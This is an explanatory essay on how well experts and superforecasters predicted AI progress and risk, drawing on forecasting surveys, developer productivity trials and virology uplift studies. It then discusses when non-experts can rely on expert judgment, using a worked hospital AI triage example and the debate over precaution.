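The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts from mid-2025 with forecasts from April and May 2026. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed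 the gap between the groups by about half. Most individuals changed their ratings little, but 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point.

Several of the panel's forecasts about AI's abilities have already proved too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. The small number of problems is a fair reason for caution, but an AI with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more only about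 5 percent of the time.

Panelists also forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80 percent success, measured by the time a human expert needs. The starting figure in April 2026 was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, published a result of 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

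*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the estimates of catastrophe that the panel gave between May 19 and June 10, 2026. Experts considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The panel used the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe.

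| Median chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, slow progress (2026) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, rapid progress (2026) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament AI experts (2022) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent. Panelists thought smaller disasters much more likely. Experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

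A single estimate of the chance of catastrophe depends on how likely each scenario is. If we ignore everything between slow and rapid progress, a 10 percent chance of rapid progress implies a 2.8 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, while a 50 percent chance implies 6 percent. The panel seems to lean toward slower progress, since its median expert expected AI to be able to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work around 2050, if that happens this century. But these forecasters have tended to underestimate the speed of AI progress, so even someone who trusts their judgment of each scenario might reasonably give rapid progress more weight than they do.

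### Forecasts one year ahead

Some groups have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed predictions that 421 people made around the start of 2025 for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
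| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most benchmarks well but were less accurate about other developments. For example, they gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high," which it did. Epoch AI suggests that the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from on such questions. Those who expected human-level AI after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

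In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, scored a wider range of forecasts after 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

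The largest forecasting error Todd describes was about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given such a solution only a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027. By October, he notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

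Todd's scoring is informal, and its timing makes forecasters seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too low by July, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year is over. Todd's own prediction of $225 billion in revenue may still turn out too high. LEAP has the same bias, because the questions that resolve early are mostly those on which progress was faster than expected. This bias can't account for errors as large as those in mathematics, but it means that "almost everyone underestimated it" may be a little too strong.

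### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Experts wrongly predicted that AI would speed up experienced programmers in an experiment at METR (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. Economists predicted that AI would cut task time by 39 percent and machine-learning experts predicted 38 percent, although both groups had received a detailed description of the trial. The tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI.

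The programmers also misjudged the effect, expecting AI to save them 24 percent of their time and still believing after they finished that it had saved them 20 percent. METR (2025) considered this misjudgment a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold in general. The trial covered only 16 programmers, who knew their own large projects extremely well and used AI tools from the first half of 2025.

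A second trial began in August 2025, but its results were inconclusive, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original programmers finished 18 percent faster with AI, and 47 new ones finished 4 percent faster, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent said they held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that gained most from AI.

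METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by giving every participant AI. Participants spent eight hours making machine-learning software run faster. Those who used Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covers a single task, and because it compares two AI models, it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. But its result makes the slowdown measured in early 2025 a poor guide to late 2026. The experts' forecast was wrong for that earlier trial, but a similar forecast might well be right for today's tools.

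### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert saw a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. This rose to 1.5 percent if an AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. Tests showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

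By the experts' own reasoning, the risk was now five times higher than they had thought. But a written test doesn't show what a beginner can do in a laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in building a virus. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, and half had only the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict what share of the novices would complete all three main tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*).

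| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about four of the roughly 77 novices with AI succeeded. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13 percent, so AI might have helped somewhat, but much less than the median forecaster expected.

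The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, mainly because they overestimated beginners rather than AI. They thought nearly a third of beginners could do the work without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while superforecasters expected AI to double it. Experts often forget how hard a skill was to learn, which may explain why the virologists misjudged something so close to their own field. Only 17 virologists took part, so the comparison between groups is rough.

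Before learning the results, these 77 people gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. By then, an AI had passed the virology test that the earlier panel said should raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two surveys included different people and defined the outbreak slightly differently, and some of the second group may have expected safeguards to offset the danger. Still, experts may not change their estimates after a test result in the way they said they would.

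### Where the errors came from

Some of these forecasters probably extrapolated from the wrong cases. Earlier experiments had found large gains from AI on small, self-contained programming jobs. In one, programmers using AI wrote a simple web server 56 percent faster. But the programmers in METR's trial already knew their projects well and had to meet strict standards that nobody had fully written down. An expert who extrapolated from the earlier results would have missed this critical difference.

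Other forecasts left out part of the process. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, examined records from 718 companies and found that AI made programmers more productive at writing code, but that the companies' output rose by less. Colleagues still had to review the extra code, and with AI agents they spent longer reviewing it and asked for more changes. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast AI writes code but ignored review would still have overestimated the gain in finished software. Similarly, anyone who assumed that success on a virology test meant being able to make a working virus left out the manual skill required.

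Some forecasters underestimated AI progress because they were unfamiliar with current AI. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt organized forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that superforecasters underestimated progress the most and, unlike machine-learning researchers, had not improved by the second year. The FrontierMath forecasts may be another example. Epoch AI's respondents knew of a reported score of 24 percent and correctly predicted about 40 percent for the end of 2025. Todd joined LEAP months later and predicted only 32 percent for the end of 2026, still more than most of the panel expected. The two surveys may have presented the benchmark differently, but knowing a good starting figure seems to have helped forecasters more than having extra months of news.

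The revenue forecasts were also too low partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. It gave respondents a combined revenue rate of $4.7 billion a year, when the companies had already reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure given, and the same growth from the correct figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly half the error in proportional terms, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

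Using AI every day doesn't necessarily correct these mistakes. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed even after months of practice, probably because they never did the same task with and without AI and so got no clear feedback. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much value AI added to their work, its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

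Todd also blames two mistakes in how he read the numbers. When he wrote in early 2025, AI progress had recently sped up, and he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a benchmark as tiny, though that doubling can represent as much progress as a later one from 10 to 20 percent. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

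### Famous denials of new technology

People who distrust expert reassurance about AI often cite experts' mistakes about earlier technologies. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and two years later they flew. In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine." Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and in 1942 he directed the first one. Toby Ord and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky have used such stories to argue that experts may think a technology is far off, or impossible, shortly before it arrives.

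Critics reply that the stories are less clear than they look. Wright made his remark privately and may have been reacting to a bad season more than making a considered forecast. Rutherford may have been trying to keep attention away from a dangerous idea. Fermi said 10 percent when a colleague asked what he meant by "remote," and events with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten.

If that last defense is right, Fermi was well calibrated, but his wording would still have misled people who relied on him. Most listeners would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than 10 percent, and they would have prepared accordingly. The argument about Rutherford has a similar weakness, since the public can't tell a deliberate understatement from an honest one.

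A more serious objection is that these cases, like the famous failures of extrapolation, became well known because the experts were wrong. It would be just as easy to collect failed promises, beginning with Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

Selected cases can still be informative if they come from a small set. If flight and nuclear energy are both among the hundred most important inventions, then leading experts failed to foresee at least 2 percent of those inventions shortly before they arrived. We can't tell from the famous stories whether the true share is 2 percent or 60 percent. One suggestion is to list technologies that broke sharply with earlier trends, whether or not anyone is known to have denied them, and then look up what experts had said beforehand. The list would still favor surprises, because sudden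 advances are harder to foresee than gradual ones, but it would include the cases in which the experts were right.

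## How far a non-expert should rely on experts

AI forecasters have made large mistakes, but officials, hospital directors and voters still have to make decisions about AI. Few of them can check an expert's reasons. People have long had the same difficulty with reactors, chemicals and vaccines.

### The case for deferring

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that people can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that an expert does. Hardwig believes that relativity is correct, but after struggling with freshman calculus he suspects he could never follow the proof. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because more of the evidence would be out of any one person's reach.

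Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself." A patient can raise objections to a diagnosis, but only someone with a doctor's training can judge whether those objections are any good. Patients who read a little and then diagnose themselves are replacing a better opinion with a worse one. Experts depend on one another in the same way. He describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

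He thinks laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert when they have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople should suspend judgment or admit they are choosing on nonrational grounds. A hospital director who must decide whether to buy a new system can't suspend judgment for long. His argument also assumes that somebody has done the necessary research, and for some parts of a new risk nobody has.

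### Evidence about the experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful that a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, and the experts' credentials, interests and track records.

Laypeople often can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. They may still notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this some evidence that the first has greater expertise. He warns that a quick, smooth answer is much weaker evidence, because people can learn to debate well without knowing the subject.

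Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they are not independent. Suppose you think a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an expert endorses 80 percent of true claims of this kind and 20 percent of false ones. If the expert endorses this claim, your probability should rise to 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same conclusion independently, it should rise to 94 percent. But if the second expert just repeats the first, it should stay at 80 percent, even if a hundred more people do the same. Goldman shows that someone who follows the first expert only sometimes also adds no evidence if they are just as likely to follow when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right. A colleague who looks for flaws in the first expert's reasoning and finds none does add evidence.

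To show the effect of interests, he cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs. Among studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Either way, company-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions so rarely that a non-expert learns little about a drug when such a study doesn't reach one, but has reason to take it seriously when it does.

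Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 an ordinary person could not have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one. An astronomer who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Once laypeople identify a few experts in this way, they can also place some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

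### What a new technology takes away

Track records are little help in deciding which experts to trust about a new technology's risk of disaster, because by the time anyone can check a forecast, it is too late to use the result. AI experts do have records of forecasting benchmark scores and company revenues, but these may be weak evidence of their skill at judging catastrophes. Credentials have a similar weakness. Surgeons train in the operations they will perform, but computer scientists who learn to build AI systems don't necessarily learn how criminals or governments will use them.

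Experts may agree only because they reasoned from the same past case, as scientists did when they used scrapie to judge the risk from mad cow disease. A layperson can test for this by asking each expert which past cases they relied on and what they would conclude without them.

An expert's interests are fairly easy to find out, but almost everyone in AI has some. Developers profit from their products, safety researchers get funding because people are worried, and well-known optimists and pessimists have reputations to protect. An expert's claim is more informative when it goes against their own interest, as when a company's employees say its product is dangerous.

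Laypeople are poorly placed to judge an expert's arguments as a whole. But they can ask whether the expert measured the thing in question or extrapolated from a related case, and whether the expert has considered how the two cases differ. An expert who can't answer probably deserves less trust on that point.

### Are expert opinions worth anything?

Mizrahi (2013) goes much further than these cautions in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*. Citing Tetlock's study of political forecasters and similar research, he claims that experts are only slightly more accurate than chance. He concludes that an expert's word is weak evidence when nothing else supports the claim, and points out that nobody would trust a watch that was right 55 percent of the time. He leaves aside cases where an expert reports what most of the field agrees on.

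The watch is a poor comparison because a watch can show 720 different times. A random guess would be right to the minute about once in 720 tries, so a watch that was right 55 percent of the time would do far better than chance. An accuracy of 55 percent is nearly worthless only on a question with two equally likely answers, and doctors choose among many possible diagnoses. Mizrahi cites a 1 in 12 chance that a diagnosis is wrong enough to cause significant harm, which is worrying, but guessing would do far worse.

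Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, replies that the evidence comes mostly from fields such as politics and economics, where prediction is unusually hard, and that experts also report established facts. He adds that some people the public takes for experts are not experts. That is true, but Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, points out that this can make the defense circular. If experts are by definition people who are usually right, of course we should trust them, but we still have to find out who they are.

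Hinton also thinks chance is the wrong benchmark. Economists predict next year's growth much better than chance, but so might anyone who reads the financial press. *Mizrahi and Seidel* concludes that expert predictions are unreliable but that this doesn't discredit expert opinion in general. That seems right, although it is not very reassuring about new risks, where much of what experts offer is prediction.

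Another reply, *Two Types of Arguments from Position to Know*, points out that an expert's testimony can't justify more confidence than the expert has. Ministers broke this rule when they cited the Southwood report on mad cow disease without mentioning its warning that it might be wrong.

Mizrahi would rather rely on decision procedures. At Cook County Hospital in Chicago, emergency staff followed a fixed procedure for patients with chest pain, and it identified 95 percent of those who were having heart attacks. It was also much better than the staff's own judgment at recognizing patients who were not having one. This is a good reason to prefer a tested procedure where one exists. But medical experts developed this one from the records of earlier patients, and a new hazard has no such records.

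### "My own view is as good"

These expert errors do not show that a layperson's opinion is as good as an expert's. The research that comes closest to supporting that conclusion is Gene Rowe and George Wright's review of expert and lay risk judgments, which Wright and colleagues summarize. A 1985 study had led many people to believe that experts judge risks more accurately. In that study, 15 experts and three groups of laypeople rated 30 hazards. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with yearly deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the laypeople's. But the instructions asked about "risk," and laypeople may have taken into account whether a danger was voluntary or controllable. The experts are also unlikely to have had expertise in all the hazards, which included mountain climbing, nuclear power and spray cans. Almost none of the other studies measured accuracy.

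In a later experiment, Wright and colleagues compared life insurance underwriters with students. Both groups overestimated how likely people were to die from various causes, and the underwriters' direct estimates were no better than the students'. But the underwriters were better at judging how many times more deaths one cause produced than another. Underwriters get little feedback, because a customer they wrongly accepted may die 20 years later. Their trainers assess them by how closely their judgments match those of senior colleagues.

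This evidence shows that nobody should assume experts estimate risks more accurately than laypeople. It doesn't show that the two groups are equally accurate in general, and experts did better than the public on Covid-19 and AI. Even where both groups are equally bad, that gives laypeople no reason to trust their own estimates. If an expert with a poor record puts a risk at 1 percent, we should take both 0.1 percent and 10 percent more seriously, rather than go back to whatever we believed before.

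Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* collects studies in which judges, doctors and programmers showed many of the same biases as novices. But a doctor can be swayed as much as a patient by how a choice is worded and still know far more about the operation.

A non-expert sometimes has a much better reason to disagree because they know something relevant that the experts don't. The Cumbrian farmers were right about grazing because they had spent years watching sheep graze. They were less reliable about where the caesium came from.

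### The public's part in risk assessment

Some judgments in a risk assessment aren't matters of expertise. Shrader-Frechette (1995), in *Evaluating the Expertise of Experts*, criticizes the official American view that scientists should assess a risk first and the public should join in only when the government decides what to do about it. She points out that even the best probability estimates often vary by a factor of 100 or more, and that experts are as prone to overconfidence as anyone else.

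Her main example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. In its 1992 evaluation, the department told scientists to find the site either suitable or unsuitable, and treated failure to prove it unsuitable as enough to call it suitable. The scientists could not answer that they didn't know yet, although the department's own reviewers unanimously warned that nobody could properly quantify the uncertainty about future earthquakes and volcanoes. A layperson can see the flaw in this way of evaluating the site without knowing any geology.

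Shrader-Frechette gives four reasons for involving the public earlier. First, how to act under scientific uncertainty is a policy question. Second, the people who may be harmed have a right to help decide how to protect themselves, even if they may be wrong. Third, risks affect things that scientists have no special authority over, such as consent and fairness to later generations. Fourth, risk assessment serves goals that a democracy should choose. She suggests that the public help set default rules, such as who has the burden of proof when the evidence is unclear.

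She says that members of the public shouldn't make the scientific judgments, but in practice these are hard to separate from value judgments. For example, she wants Nevadans to help decide when to use a groundwater model that underestimates flow through fractured rock. Hydrologists need to work out how badly the model underestimates the flow before the people who drink the water can sensibly help decide how large a safety margin to add.

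### Relying on experts part by part

A non-expert can also rely on an expert for one part of a risk but not for another. In an invented example, a company offers a hospital an AI system that decides which emergency patients need urgent care. The hospital sees 40,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 2,000 need urgent care. Its nurses recognize 90 percent of those 2,000 and miss 200. In a test on 50,000 past records from another hospital, the system recognized 95 percent of the patients who needed urgent care. At that rate, it would miss 100 a year at the first hospital.

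The director can largely accept the engineers' word for the test result after asking whether they used those records to develop the system. It is also worth asking whether the records show who needed urgent care or only who received it.

Performance at the director's own hospital is an extrapolation. Suppose the system recognizes 98 percent of urgent patients under 65 but only 88 percent of older ones. At the test hospital, 70 percent of urgent patients were under 65, which gives the 95 percent. If only 30 percent are under 65 here, the system will recognize

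0.3 × 98% + 0.7 × 88% = 91%

and miss 180 patients a year, hardly fewer than the nurses do. There may also be differences that nobody has measured.

The engineers probably know little about how nurses will respond to the system. If nurses keep checking the patients it ranks as less urgent and catch half of the urgent cases it missed, the number missed falls to 90. But if the system also gives false alarms for a fifth of the non-urgent patients, about four in five of its alarms will be false, and nurses may start to ignore its alarms. If they dismiss a tenth of the correct alarms and no longer catch the system's misses, the number missed rises to about 360. In that case, the nurses' behavior matters more than the difference between the two hospitals.

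Records contain very little data on rare failures. A type of failure that is absent from 50,000 records could still affect 1 patient in 17,000, or more than two a year at this hospital. Even that calculation assumes that failures affect patients independently. A faulty software update could affect everyone who arrives that night, and a new disease would not be in the old records.

| Part | Evidence | Whom to ask | What to ask |
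|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past records | A direct test | The company's engineers | Had the system seen these records before? |
| Accuracy at this hospital | Extrapolation | Statisticians and the hospital's own doctors | Which patients differ here, and how well does it do on them? |
| Staff behavior | Other hospitals' experience, if any | Nurses and researchers who study automation | What happens after the tenth false alarm of the night? |
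| Rare failures | Almost none | Safety engineers and computer staff | What could go wrong for many patients at once, and who would notice? |

An engineer who answers the first question well may sound just as sure about the other three. For each part, the director can ask how many similar cases the expert has seen through to the end.

### Deciding when the experts' knowledge gives out

Even after asking all this, the director won't know how well the system will work. One response is to look for an option that does well under several estimates. The hospital could let nurses decide as before and allow the system to raise a patient's priority but not lower it. It would then miss an urgent patient only if both the nurses and the system did. The table assumes that patients who are hard for one to recognize are usually hard for the other too.

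| Urgent patients missed per year | System as good as in the test | Adjusted for older patients | Much worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| System alone | 100 | 180 | 400 |
| Nurses, with system able to raise priority | 80 | 100 | 160 |

The third option misses the fewest patients in every column, so the director doesn't need to know which estimate is right. However, its false alarms make other patients wait longer. It also depends on the nurses staying as careful as before, which the hospital can check by having them record their own judgment before they see the system's output.

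Often no option is best under every estimate. If the director had to choose between the nurses alone and the system alone, it would help to work out what probability would change the decision. Suppose the system will miss either 180 patients or 400. On average, it then misses fewer than the nurses only if the chance of 400 misses is below about 9 percent. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 9 percent.

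The hospital can also collect the missing data before it relies on the system. It could run the system for four weeks without showing anyone its recommendations, then compare them with what happened to the patients. About 150 urgent patients would arrive in that time. A system that recognizes 95 percent of them would miss about 8, and one that recognizes 80 percent would miss about 31, so even a short trial would probably reveal a serious problem.

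A silent trial can't show how nurses will react, so the next step might be to use the system openly on one shift. The hospital should be able to go back at each stage, so nurses need to keep practicing the job without the system. Some steps can't be undone, such as publishing an AI model for anyone to download, because the company can't recall the copies. Small steps also reveal little about rare failures, or about dangers that appear only when a system becomes more capable or many people use it.

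### For and against precaution

Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing a real effect. Shrader-Frechette thinks risk assessors should do the opposite. When the probabilities are uncertain and the outcome could be catastrophic, she favors maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. There is a good argument for this when a harm is permanent, because people who wait can usually still go ahead later. False alarms and missed harms may also hurt different people, and those who would suffer the missed harm often had no say.

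The main objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. Anyone following it would always choose the nurses alone over the system alone, because the nurses miss 200 patients at worst and the system misses 400. But if the system had only a 2 percent chance of missing 400 and otherwise missed 180, it would miss about 184 on average. Choosing the nurses would then mean about 16 more missed patients a year. These patients would be just as badly off as the victims of a faulty computer, though harder to notice.

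Maximin also gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Someone who wants to pause AI development can describe a catastrophe that advanced AI might cause. An opponent can describe a pandemic that AI might have prevented, or a pause that leaves the least careful developers in front. The decision then depends on who imagines the worse disaster. A strict burden of proof has a similar defect, because until a technology has been in use for a long time, nobody can prove that a rare failure won't happen. The experts who warn of disaster can also be wrong.

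The case for precaution is therefore strongest when the harm would be large and permanent, little would be lost by waiting, and people can use the time to learn something. The silent trial at the hospital takes only four weeks and answers an important question. With advanced AI, people disagree about how much would be lost by a delay, whether other countries would join it, and whether safety researchers would use the time well. A government considering a pause needs to estimate these things as well as the danger, and AI researchers are not the leading experts on most of them.
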